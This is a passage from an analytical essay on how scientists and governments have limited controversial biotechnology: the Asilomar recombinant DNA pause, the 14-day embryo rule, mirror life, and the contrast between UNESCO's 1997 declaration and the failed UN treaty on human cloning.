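Some evidence suggests the same thing happened with cloning. Mu-ming Poo, a co-author of the 2018 monkey paper, said that no technical barrier to cloning primates remained, but that "society will not permit" its extension to humans, BioEdge reported. HuffPost's *Should We Really Fear Reproductive Human Cloning?*, an opinion piece, blames American state bans largely on lawmakers' "emotional and often illogical repugnance". A young scientist who sees colleagues react like that is unlikely to apply for a grant. The bans could even partly explain cloning's very low success rates, since IVF clinics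 improved by treating patients and nobody could practise cloning on people.

The animal work makes it hard to believe that cloning has stayed difficult because of stigma about cloning people. Scientists have been free to clone farm animals since Dolly, and companies sell the service. Yet Liao and colleagues still give live birth rates of only 1–3% for most mammals and 5–20% for cattle.

The stigma explanation also fits the timing poorly, because Seed and the Raëlians came forward when the outcry was loudest. Disgust may still have deterred the competent scientists they would have needed. If so, looking at countries without a ban won't settle the matter, because working on cloning there could still damage a scientist's reputation elsewhere. Confidential surveys of infertile couples and fertility doctors would be more useful. If many would consider cloning provided it were safe and nobody would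 shun them, then demand exists and something is suppressing it.

Safer cloning would be an even better test. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which opposes cloning, predicts that arguments for it will gain ground if worries about safety fade. The placenta technique from Shanghai might one day ease those worries. If private clinics then began to offer cloning, that would suggest danger had been holding people back. If they didn't, stigma and law would seem more important, though the reason might also be that hardly anyone wants to raise their own genetic twin.

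## The view that scientists' own rules did most of the work

If disapproval from colleagues kept competent scientists away from human cloning, perhaps the scientists set the limit and governments merely wrote it down. The same could be true of other limits. Biologists in rival countries read the same journals and attend the same conferences, and a discovery brings them no credit until other biologists accept it. They also tend to hear about a new danger years before any minister does. On this view, biologists agree on a rule among themselves, and governments, which have few experts of their own, adopt it later. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also treats shared norms and like-minded communities of experts as important to governing a technology.

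### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing an experiment to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events in detail. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on recombinant DNA, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

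Within two years a new enzyme had made it easy to splice DNA from different species. Researchers heard about this at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, and someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two of the researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. The academy chose Berg to lead it. He met six colleagues in April 1974. He later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

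They did so in a letter that July, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

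Berg had no power to make anyone obey. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, nevertheless gave up experiments he had already started, and sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions. The French government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grants. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, wished that the Americans had been less pompous. (A word had dropped out of the version in *Nature*, which made it look as if they had banned his own research.)

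These scientists gave up more than anyone who has refrained from cloning a person, because they knew how to do the experiments and were competing to do them first. But they paused for only about seven months, and the letter announcing the pause also called for the meeting that would end it.

### The Asilomar meeting

About 140 people gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Berg had chosen the scientists himself, and roughly two in five came from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

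The participants wanted to restart their research without letting anything dangerous escape, and they agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. A working group under Donald Brown sorted experiments into three levels of hazard and set containment conditions for each. Some of these conditions were physical, such as the use of a high-security laboratory. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, also pressed for biological containment, in which researchers would use weakened viruses and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory.

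Nobody knew how dangerous these experiments were, because the evidence could only have come from doing them. Brown's group put work with random pieces of mammalian DNA in its highest class. This dismayed the people who did such work, since few laboratories were secure enough for it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, demanded an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

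On the third evening, lawyers explained how the law of negligence and workers' compensation might apply to an accident. One of them remarked that the US secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. So they agreed partly because they feared what governments would do otherwise.

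The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and participants approved it the next day, with four or five voting against. Watson and Stanley Cohen were among the opponents. Cohen refused to support a text whose wording he had not seen.

Five Soviet scientists attended. At the end their spokesman, A. A. Bayev, said that he and his colleagues agreed with the consensus, and that the scientific community could be united even in a politically divided world. To Fredrickson, his remarks also sounded wistful and suggested that molecular biology was lagging in the Soviet Union, where Stalin's rule had badly damaged genetics. In 1978 Fredrickson visited Bayev in Moscow and gave him a copy of the proposed changes to the American rules.

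This is good evidence that scientists could agree across the Cold War divide, but it shows little about their governments. Bayev could not commit the Soviet state, which was then running a secret biological weapons programme. Fredrickson himself observes that scientists judge one another's discoveries internationally, while each country judges the ethics of its own scientists' work, mainly because it pays for that work.

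### How the guidelines became official, and then looser

The day after the Asilomar meeting, a new NIH committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The day they came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). A French committee also used the Asilomar guidelines in setting France's safety limits.

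The theory predicts this, though it helped that the NIH already funded so much of the research. A government that funded less would have needed a new law, and the bills that members of Congress drafted at the time led to years of argument.

The strict rules did not last long. Scientists who met at Falmouth in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from the end of 1978. That was sensible, since the feared accidents had not happened. But it means we can't learn from Asilomar whether scientists would keep to a strict limit for decades if a technique stayed both useful and dangerous.

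### The 14-day limit on growing embryos

Scientists have kept one other limit for much longer. In many countries they may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The rule originally came from a British committee of inquiry rather than from scientists themselves. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* recounts that Britain set up the committee in 1982 in response to IVF. The committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, proposed the limit in 1984.

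The primitive streak, a faint line that shows where the body's axis will form, appears at around 14 days. Warnock admitted that the exact number was somewhat arbitrary, but she wanted one that a regulator could enforce. People who disagree about when an embryo becomes a person can still agree on its age. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

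Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research in Britain, researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Many other countries then copied the limit, some in statutes and some in guidelines for scientists. In Britain, at least, the state wrote the rule and the scientists accepted it, contrary to the theory.

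They had little reason to object. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, says the limit was "a truly academic issue" for most of its history, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. That changed in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. The American team, at Rockefeller University in New York, was following a guideline; no federal law required it to stop.

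The guideline soon loosened. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose rules laboratories in many countries follow, took longer experiments off its list of forbidden work and suggested that review committees might consider them case by case where the law and public opinion allowed. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that in 2024 the HFEA recommended a maximum of 28 days, also with case-by-case approval. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it. The legal limit in Britain was still 14 days, which only Parliament can change.

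In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is suspicious that scientists accepted the limit when it hardly restricted them and began calling for an extension once they could reach it. She argues that the public supports an extension because it expects medical benefits that it heard about from the scientists who want to do the research. She wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, is more sympathetic. She agrees that the decision belongs to society, but she thinks the Nuffield review helped to give society a say, partly through a citizens' summit of 110 people. She also argues that researchers can't find out why some pregnancies fail unless they can study the stages at which things go wrong.

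Smajdor is right that the limit did not hold researchers back for its first 25 years. Since 2016 it has, and they appear to have kept it while campaigning to change it. Keeping it for those ten years is more impressive than keeping the Asilomar pause for seven months. But if Parliament takes the council's advice, ten years may also be about as long as scientists will tolerate a limit that gets in their way.

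### The Tianjin Guidelines

Chinese and American experts tried more deliberately to write rules across a political divide when they drew up the Tianjin Guidelines of 2021. A biosafety centre at Tianjin University led the work with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies. The guidelines contain ten principles that universities and laboratories can put into their own codes of conduct. For example, scientists should consider how somebody could misuse their research, including when they publish it. No principle forbids a particular experiment, so it is hard to know whether the guidelines have changed what anyone does.

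They have at least won admirers in several rival countries. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), drawn from talks between American, Chinese and other experts, holds them up as a precedent for codes of conduct on the use of AI in biology. Institutions in China, the United States, Russia and India endorsed the recommendations. The paper evidently doesn't treat codes as enough, since it also recommends that governments consider compulsory rules where competition stops companies from adopting safe practices voluntarily.

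Governments have been slower to agree. In August 2026 the United States tried to strike the guidelines from a diplomatic text in Geneva, five years after an American university had helped to write them. Five years after Asilomar, the American government had already written that conference's principles into official rules and then loosened them. It may find it harder to accept guidelines named after a Chinese city than guidelines from a conference centre in California.

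### Mirror organisms

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from the right-handed form and its proteins from the left-handed one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would fail to control them. If so, an outbreak might be impossible to stop.

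The group included Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, who called scientists "the first line of defense" against misuse. At least a few of the signatories were giving up a project of their own. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that several had shared a $3 million American grant in 2019 to work towards creating mirror life.

*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes what followed. A German government committee on biological safety examined the warning and supported its main findings. Scientists, ethicists and security experts then met at Asilomar and in Paris, and scientists met again in Manchester to discuss where to draw red lines. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, set up a policy group whose leading members include Liu Chenli, the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.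 WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions early work towards mirror bacteria, but according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories believe nobody is pursuing them any longer.

The agreement is wide but not complete. The SNS newsletter *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) reports that Ting Zhu, a leading Chinese researcher in the field, did not sign the warning and does not want to stop. This is weak evidence about his plans, and a scientist can study mirror molecules without wanting to build a mirror organism. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus for *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that immune systems and some antibiotics would probably cope better than the warning suggests, and that drug-resistant germs are a greater threat.

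Deciding which earlier research to stop is harder than ruling out the organism itself. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by the United Nations University, considers mirror molecules a low risk and self-replicating mirror life an extraordinarily high one. Some mirror molecules might make good drugs. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of a later warning, argues that the limit should be well short of a living organism, because if it were set just before the point of disaster, a small breach would put everyone at risk. But an earlier limit would forbid work that some scientists find useful. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in Britain, suggests starting with a global moratorium on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror cells. Few people would object to this, because hardly anyone says they are doing such research.

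The case of mirror bacteria looks a lot like human cloning. A scientist who promises not to make them gives up very little for now. Cuéllar and colleagues think that mirror bacteria offer no substantial benefit, since chemists can already make the useful molecules by ordinary means. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that the bacteria are ten to thirty years away. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that even a ten-year programme would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

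A government might disagree with the scientists. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that somebody may disbelieve the scientists or assume that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. They advise the United States to work with China above all, because an agreement among American allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also want Washington to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. They recommend monitoring and verification rather than relying on scientists' promises alone. In July 2026, nineteen months after the original warning, BBC Science Focus reported that a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still under consideration.

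### Who gets to define the problem

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, two American scholars of science and society, object to scientists setting their own rules. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises their case and that of several other critics. The scientists at Asilomar asked how to keep modified organisms inside the laboratory, but had no plans to discuss whether anybody should make them or who would profit. The critics say that once a few experts have defined the problem, the public can only react to their solution, and regulators spend their time catching up. Hurlbut argues that citizens should first decide together what they want from a technology, rather than let the people who stand to gain from it decide for them.

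Fredrickson's account includes much that critics can use. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included respected geneticists. The group called for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French delegates, was concerned that nobody had invited ecologists with a wider view. Anderson called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" and complained that hardly anyone there had handled dangerous germs.

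Berg defended the meeting, arguing that it worked because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. It made laboratories safer, and scientists also avoided stricter regulation, which he counted as a success. Even Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who disliked how the organisers had run the meeting, admitted that they might have lost control of the issues if they had let more people in. The public soon became involved as well. Cambridge held its debate, members of Congress drafted bills, and from 1979 a wider range of people sat on the NIH's advisory committee. Critics can fairly answer that all of this public involvement came after the scientists had gone back to work.

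The defence has also weakened with time. In 2000 many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar for a 25th-anniversary meeting with philosophers, lawyers and officials. The participants agreed that the old model no longer suited new technologies. The quarrel over modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not satisfy people. Many geneticists also had commercial interests by then, which made it harder to trust them to regulate themselves. Organisers of later meetings, including the summits on human genome editing, tried to involve more ethicists and lawyers, but Jasanoff and Hurlbut wanted a new global institution that would bring in a much wider range of views. Blue and Hogan make the same complaint about the AI principles that Aguirre's Future of Life Institute drew up at Asilomar in 2017.

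The critics are probably right that Asilomar was undemocratic, but its narrow agenda may have helped scientists from both sides of the Cold War to agree. Bayev only had to agree about laboratory safety, on which Moscow and Washington had no public dispute. A conference on the moral standing of embryos, or on who should own modified organisms, would have given the delegates far more to disagree about. Diplomats could not limit themselves to safety in this way when they took up human cloning.

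## How opposed states agreed at UNESCO and failed at the United Nations

In 1997, governments jointly condemned human cloning at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. On 11 November, less than nine months after the news of Dolly, UNESCO's members adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights "unanimously and by acclamation", as UNESCO puts it, meaning that nobody called for a vote. From 2001, most of the same governments tried to agree a treaty with the same condemnation at the United Nations in New York, and failed. In 2005 they settled for a declaration that fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for. Several of those that voted against it immediately said that it would change nothing.

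Both texts contain phrases that opposed governments could read in different ways. Diplomats tend to see such phrases as necessary for agreement, while critics complain that wording acceptable to everyone commits governments to nothing. Events mostly support the diplomats in UNESCO's case and the critics in the UN's.

### How UNESCO's members wrote the 1997 declaration

Experts did most of the drafting. In *The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (2003), the Spanish biochemist Federico Mayor recalls that he set up the International Bioethics Committee in 1992, when he was UNESCO's director-general, to write the text. Noëlle Lenoir, a member of France's Constitutional Council, chaired the committee. Its legal commission spent almost four years on a draft, which it approved in December 1996. Government experts reviewed the draft in July 1997, and UNESCO's full membership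 adopted the declaration that November.

This order probably helped. The committee's members did not take instructions from their governments, so when officials began to negotiate, they had a nearly finished text and only a few months to change it. The drafters had also chosen a declaration over a treaty because they thought it would win support faster for a few leading principles. They approved their draft two months before the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, became public, so the sentence on reproductive cloning was presumably a late addition.

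The United States had no vote on the declaration because it had left UNESCO at the end of 1984. Britain, which left a year later, rejoined in July 1997, in time to vote. But American absence can't fully explain why everyone agreed, since the UN General Assembly, to which the United States did belong, endorsed the declaration in 1998. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023, so it was not a member when UNESCO adopted its recommendation on artificial intelligence in 2021. It is still a member but has given notice that it will leave on 31 December 2026.

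### What governments left vague in 1997

In Article 1 of the text, governments called the human genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense". Calling something heritage can have legal consequences. Under the law of the sea, the deep seabed is "the common heritage of mankind", so no state may own any of it and all of them should share in the profits from mining it. A government that disliked companies patenting genes might have wanted something similar for the genome, and one with a large biotechnology industry would have refused. Both could accept "symbolic" heritage because it kept the word without creating legal obligations.

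Article 4 leaves just as much room for interpretation. It prohibits financial gains from the human genome "in its natural state", but a company that has isolated a gene in the laboratory can argue that the gene is no longer in that state.

Governments were much firmer about cloned babies. Under Article 11, practices contrary to human dignity "shall not be permitted", and the example given is reproductive cloning, the only technique the declaration condemns outright. The declaration does not mention research cloning or use the word "embryo". Governments that funded embryo research could therefore continue to do so, while those that regarded embryos as people could hope to add research cloning later, because Article 11 also invites states to work together to identify other such practices.

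Changes to the germline fall somewhere in between. They come up only in Article 24, which sets out the duties of the International Bioethics Committee. Governments asked the committee for advice on practices that "could be" contrary to human dignity, and gave germline interventions as an example. This was a retreat, since European governments had included a ban on such changes in the Oviedo Convention that April. Those who wanted a worldwide ban could say that the practice was now officially suspect, while the others had agreed only to an inquiry. The committee called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing in 2015, eighteen years later.

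Parts of the declaration are specific, though. Governments agreed that research on a person's genome should require that person's free and informed consent, that people may refuse to learn the results of their own genetic tests, and that anyone injured by an intervention in their genome deserves compensation. They also recognised the freedom of research as part of the freedom of thought.

They created no way to enforce these principles. Koïchiro Matsuura, Mayor's successor, called the follow-up system "quite an innovation" for a text without binding force. Much of it was publicity. The 1999 guidelines propose translations, seminars, school programmes and multimedia exhibitions for young people, along with new national ethics committees. An ethics committee might make a hospital more careful, but none of this would have stopped the scientists who were then promising the first human clone.

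### The bioethics declaration of 2005

UNESCO's members used the same method in October 2005, when they adopted the *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) by acclamation. It is a broader text that covers medicine and the life sciences generally. This time the United States was a member, and it sent a delegation to the talks where government experts produced the final wording.

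The members left human dignity undefined and took no position on research cloning or on when a person's life begins. On heritable changes, they agreed only to give "due regard" to the effects of the life sciences on future generations, including their genetic constitution. A member could comply by considering those effects, whatever it then chose to allow.

Richard Ashcroft, a British bioethicist, complained that the surviving text was "too limited to be prescriptive in any effective way" and dealt only superficially with the main controversies. Some critics also thought that UNESCO had taken on work that belonged to the World Health Organization. Ashcroft acknowledged that others welcomed the declaration as guidance for countries, especially developing ones, that had no effective laws on bioethics. Both views can be right, because a health ministry that is starting from nothing may well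 find general principles useful, even though they won't help it with the questions that governments disagree about.

### A treaty against something that nobody defended

France and Germany put a treaty against reproductive cloning on the General Assembly's agenda in 2001, according to the United Nations (2004). It looked like an easy subject to agree on. Fertility doctors and Raëlians were promising cloned babies, and that December the Assembly set up a committee to consider the treaty. The committee met the following February and began by hearing from five experts on genetics and bioethics.

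Before governments could negotiate a treaty, they had to agree on a mandate setting out what it should cover, and they never did. Costa Rica, with support from the United States, wanted a convention against all human cloning. The United Nations lists 45 states as sponsors of a 2003 resolution for this. Belgium and 13 other states sponsored a rival resolution for a treaty that would have required every party to ban reproductive cloning but let each one ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

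The two sides debated the issue again in October 2004. Roberto Tovar, Costa Rica's foreign minister, told the Assembly's legal committee that there was no essential difference between an embryo, a foetus, a child and an adult. Susan Moore, speaking for the United States, said that banning only reproductive cloning would in effect authorise people to create human embryos in order to destroy them. The United Nations' *Ethical Issues Stressed as Legal Committee Continues Debate on Two Draft Texts* (2004) records her conclusion that a partial ban was unacceptable.

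Supporters of the wider ban also had practical arguments. The Holy See's observer pointed out that a cloned embryo looks just like one from IVF. If laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, a clinic could transfer one to a patient's uterus, probably without anyone noticing. Several delegates feared that researchers would pay poor women in developing countries for their eggs.

The United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005) records Sir Emyr Jones Parry's reply for Britain. He said that British law already banned one kind of cloning and allowed the other, but researchers needed a licence and had to stop at 14 days. He did not expect them to need an endless supply of eggs, because Britain had opened a bank that could grow more of the same stem cells and share them. He also warned that if the UN started work on a total ban, Britain would not join the talks or sign the result.

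The argument about enforcement was serious. A total ban would have been easier to police, because any cloned human embryo would be proof of an offence. But such a treaty would have bound only the states that joined it, and Britain, China, Japan and South Korea all wanted to keep research cloning legal. Marc Pecsteen, Belgium's delegate, made this point when he warned against "a symbolic victory lacking any genuine effect".

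### Positions that didn't follow a simple religious divide

China's delegate, Jia Guide, called reproductive cloning a violation of human dignity and research cloning a potential source of new treatments. China at first wanted a treaty that left out research cloning, then agreed to discuss it separately once the treaty was finished. In October 2004 it offered to accept rules on research cloning in the treaty itself, which it called "a major concession". The concession was substantial, but it didn't bring the other side any closer. Costa Rica wanted to ban research cloning, and regulating it would have implied that it was acceptable.

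India had forbidden reproductive cloning in its medical research guidelines since 1997. Its delegate objected to a total ban partly because developing countries already faced open and hidden restrictions on access to technology. He thought each country had a right to choose its own methods as long as they respected universally accepted standards of dignity.

Germany and France had strict cloning laws but did not try to impose them on everyone else, which makes it especially hard to describe the quarrel as one between strict countries and permissive ones. German law banned all cloning, and Germany would have liked the rest of the world to do the same. France had just banned both kinds, although its new law allowed some research on embryos for five years. Christian Much, the German delegate, had "very serious doubts" that a split vote could lead to a treaty that every country would ratify.

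A change of government could also make a country switch sides. Spain sponsored the total ban in 2003, elected a Socialist government in March 2004, and a year later told the Assembly that it favoured research cloning.

Delegates who defended research cloning expected a great deal from it. South Korea's representative said that it might give hope to hundreds of millions of patients. Hwang Woo Suk's results had appeared earlier that year, and nobody had yet exposed them as fraudulent. The treatments did not yet exist, but governments that expected cures for diseases such as diabetes were reluctant to give up the research, while nobody expected similar benefits from cloning babies.

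### One vote, one word and three votes

On 6 November 2003, Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, asked the legal committee to postpone the whole subject for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Belgium supported the motion because it thought a vote on either draft would be divisive. Uganda, which belonged to the Islamic group but had also sponsored the total ban, spoke against the delay. The United Nations reported that day that Nigeria's delegate recalled the committee's earlier one-year delay and asked why this one should be two years and whether the next would be four.

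The General Assembly did not act on this advice and put the subject back on the agenda for 2004, when the same two camps reached the same deadlock. That November they gave up on a treaty and decided to write a declaration instead. Italy supplied a text to replace both drafts. Costa Rica's delegate said that most of its language came from Belgium, with a "small but clever change" by the Italians, who had replaced "human being" with "human life". Many people doubt that a five-day-old embryo is a human being, but it is much harder to deny that it is human and alive.

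The main paragraph of the final text calls on states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible" with human dignity and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all human cloning is incompatible with dignity and states should ban all of it. It can also mean "to the extent that", which leaves each state to decide which forms are incompatible. China's delegate complained that the phrase was wrong in the Chinese version.

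The legal committee met to vote on the afternoon of 18 February 2005. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) shows how close it came to a clearer text. Belgium proposed three amendments:

- The committee agreed, by 59 votes to 47 with 41 abstentions, to quote UNESCO's Article 11 on reproductive cloning in the preamble. The United States, Italy and Costa Rica voted against even this.
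- It refused, by 57 to 48 with 42 abstentions, to delete a paragraph on protecting human life.
- It also refused, by 55 to 52 with 42 abstentions, to ask states in plain words to prohibit reproductive cloning and to keep the "inasmuch as" condition for other forms only.

A margin of three votes kept an unconditional call to ban reproductive cloning out of the main text, though every government present claimed to want such a ban. Costa Rica's delegate argued that Belgium was wrecking the last chance of consensus, but little consensus remained by then. The committee approved the declaration by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The committee's chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, said, "It is what it is, with its weaknesses and strengths," according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

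The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The voting lists are a poor guide to which states were for or against cloning.

| State | Position on research cloning | Two-year delay (2003) | Plain call to ban reproductive cloning (February 2005) | Declaration in the Assembly (March 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wanted a worldwide ban | Against | Against | For |
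| Germany | Banned it at home | For | Abstained | For |
| Russia | Would allow it under national law | For | For | Absent, but later said it had meant to vote for |
| China | Allowed it under strict control | For | For | Against |
| Britain | Licensed it | For | For | Against |
| India | Considered it case by case | For | For | Against |
| Canada | Banned it at home | Abstained | For | Against |
| Norway | Banned it at home | Against | Abstained | Against |

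All eight of these governments opposed reproductive cloning. China, Britain and India repeated this when explaining their votes against the declaration, and each said it had voted no because people might read the text as a ban on research cloning too. Norway had sponsored the total ban but saw no merit in a non-binding statement that divided the members. Canada prohibited every form of human cloning, but its delegate thought the text strayed into reproductive rights. He may have been right, because the American delegate welcomed the committee's vote as a step towards "a culture of life", a phrase popular with opponents of abortion.

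The United States and Russia both supported the text in committee and then interpreted it in opposite ways. The American delegate said it called on states to outlaw all forms of human cloning without delay. The Russian delegate said states would ban reproductive cloning while allowing research cloning to develop within a suitable legal framework. South Africa, which abstained, told the Assembly that the ambiguity was deliberate, so that countries could continue their research.

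The declaration seems to have changed very little. United Nations (2005) and the UN's committee records show that Britain, Belgium, Japan and South Korea made clear that they would keep their existing policies. The United States urged other countries to pass laws, but Congress has never banned human cloning.

### Why one text succeeded and the other failed

Governments stopped trying to write a treaty in November 2004 and still could not agree, so a treaty's binding force may explain only why the talks went badly at first. Four years of argument had presumably left governments less willing to compromise.

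A better objection to any comparison with 1997 is that UNESCO's members met before scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, in 1998. Hardly anybody yet had a reason to defend research cloning, so the members gave up nothing by leaving it out. By 2004, one side expected research cloning to cure diseases, and the other expected laboratories to make and destroy embryos in large numbers.

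For this reason, UNESCO's second declaration makes a fairer comparison. Its members adopted it seven months after the Assembly's vote on cloning, when everyone knew about stem cells. The United States belonged to both bodies by then. Neither text was binding, and both rely on human dignity without defining it. UNESCO's members even agreed to respect "the life of human beings", which is very close to the phrase that had divided them in New York. But nobody at UNESCO asked them to prohibit anything they disagreed about.

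The UN most likely failed because one group of states tied a narrow ban that everyone wanted to a wider one that many rejected. Vanu Gopala Menon, Singapore's delegate, said the wider campaign had "hijacked" the original aim. He had wanted governments to act where they agreed and respect their differences elsewhere. UNESCO had taken roughly that approach in 1997.

Menon was a little unfair to his opponents. If they had accepted the narrow treaty first, the states that allowed research cloning would have had what they wanted and no reason to resume negotiations. The Belgian draft also listed regulation of research cloning as one of the permitted choices. To anyone who thinks an embryo is a person, a UN treaty with that list looks like official permission to kill. UNESCO's members had avoided this problem in 1997 by saying nothing about research cloning, and China had originally proposed the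 same for the treaty. Nobody can know whether Costa Rica and the United States would have accepted silence, but they would have found it easier to defend at home than a list of options.

States also lost little by refusing to compromise. Any government that wanted to ban cloning could do so in its own law, and nobody was able to clone a baby. If the Raëlians had cloned one, as they claimed, the states that blocked a narrow ban would have found their position much harder to defend.

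The two bodies also used vague wording differently. UNESCO's 1997 declaration was vague about patents, embryos and the germline, but its Article 11 clearly forbids reproductive cloning. At the UN, governments put the vague words into the ban itself, so its scope is unclear, and they read out conflicting interpretations of it on the day of the vote. A government may accept an unclear sentence in the hope that its own reading will prevail or that the matter will never come up. Britain had little reason to hope for either, because the American delegate was telling everyone that the text meant a total ban.

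### Whether "dignity" means anything

Ruth Macklin, an American medical ethicist, had already attacked the idea of dignity, on which both texts depend. In a December 2003 editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, she called it "a useless concept". She argued that appeals to dignity in medicine often mean only that doctors should respect patients as persons by asking for their consent, keeping their secrets and not discriminating against them. We already have clearer words for these duties, she said, and other appeals to dignity are just slogans. One of her examples was *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, a report by an American presidential council. She wrote that the idea was hopelessly vague without criteria for telling when someone has violated dignity.

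In the UN debates, delegates appealed to human dignity both for and against research cloning. Costa Rica's foreign minister said that all cloning was an affront to human dignity. South Korea's delegate said that research cloning could enhance human dignity, because it might relieve the suffering of millions. Neither could prove the other wrong, since they had no agreed test of what dignity required. India's delegate opposed reproductive cloning completely without resting his case on dignity, telling the Assembly that its safety, success, usefulness and ethics were all doubtful.

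Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar then at the University of Zurich, defends the word "dignity". In *Human dignity and human rights as a common ground*, Andorno (2009) concedes that UNESCO's members did not define it in their 2005 declaration, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it as rhetoric, because he sees a real concern for the worth of human beings behind it. He doesn't expect dignity to solve most practical dilemmas on its own, and he relies on human rights for that. He also regards the declaration as a legal document that extends human rights law into medicine. This seems generous, since the declaration binds nobody, although judges can use such texts to help them interpret binding laws.

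The 1997 declaration fits his account fairly well, since it refers to dignity alongside specific rights to consent, confidentiality and compensation. Macklin could reply that governments might have kept the rights and removed the references to dignity, and she would be right about most of the articles.

Reproductive cloning is a harder case for her. At present, most clones would die or be born ill, which is a good reason to object that has nothing to do with dignity. If scientists solved that problem, the child could not easily complain that cloning had wronged it, because without cloning it would not exist, and the parents would have consented. Anyone who still objected would need another reason, perhaps that parents should not choose a child to be a copy of somebody else. Governments agreed to something similar in Article 2 of the 1997 declaration, which says that dignity requires respect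 for each person's uniqueness. This argument is far from conclusive, since identical twins share their genes and are no less unique as people, but "respect for autonomy" doesn't obviously cover it.

Whichever view of dignity is right, diplomats found the word useful. China and Costa Rica both called reproductive cloning an offence against human dignity. A Communist government and a Catholic one would probably never have agreed on why, but UNESCO's declaration did not require them to, because it named the act it condemned. In 2005 the UN's members tried to use the same word to decide which acts to condemn, and they would have needed to agree on what it meant to do so.

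## Whether binding law adds anything: the Oviedo Convention

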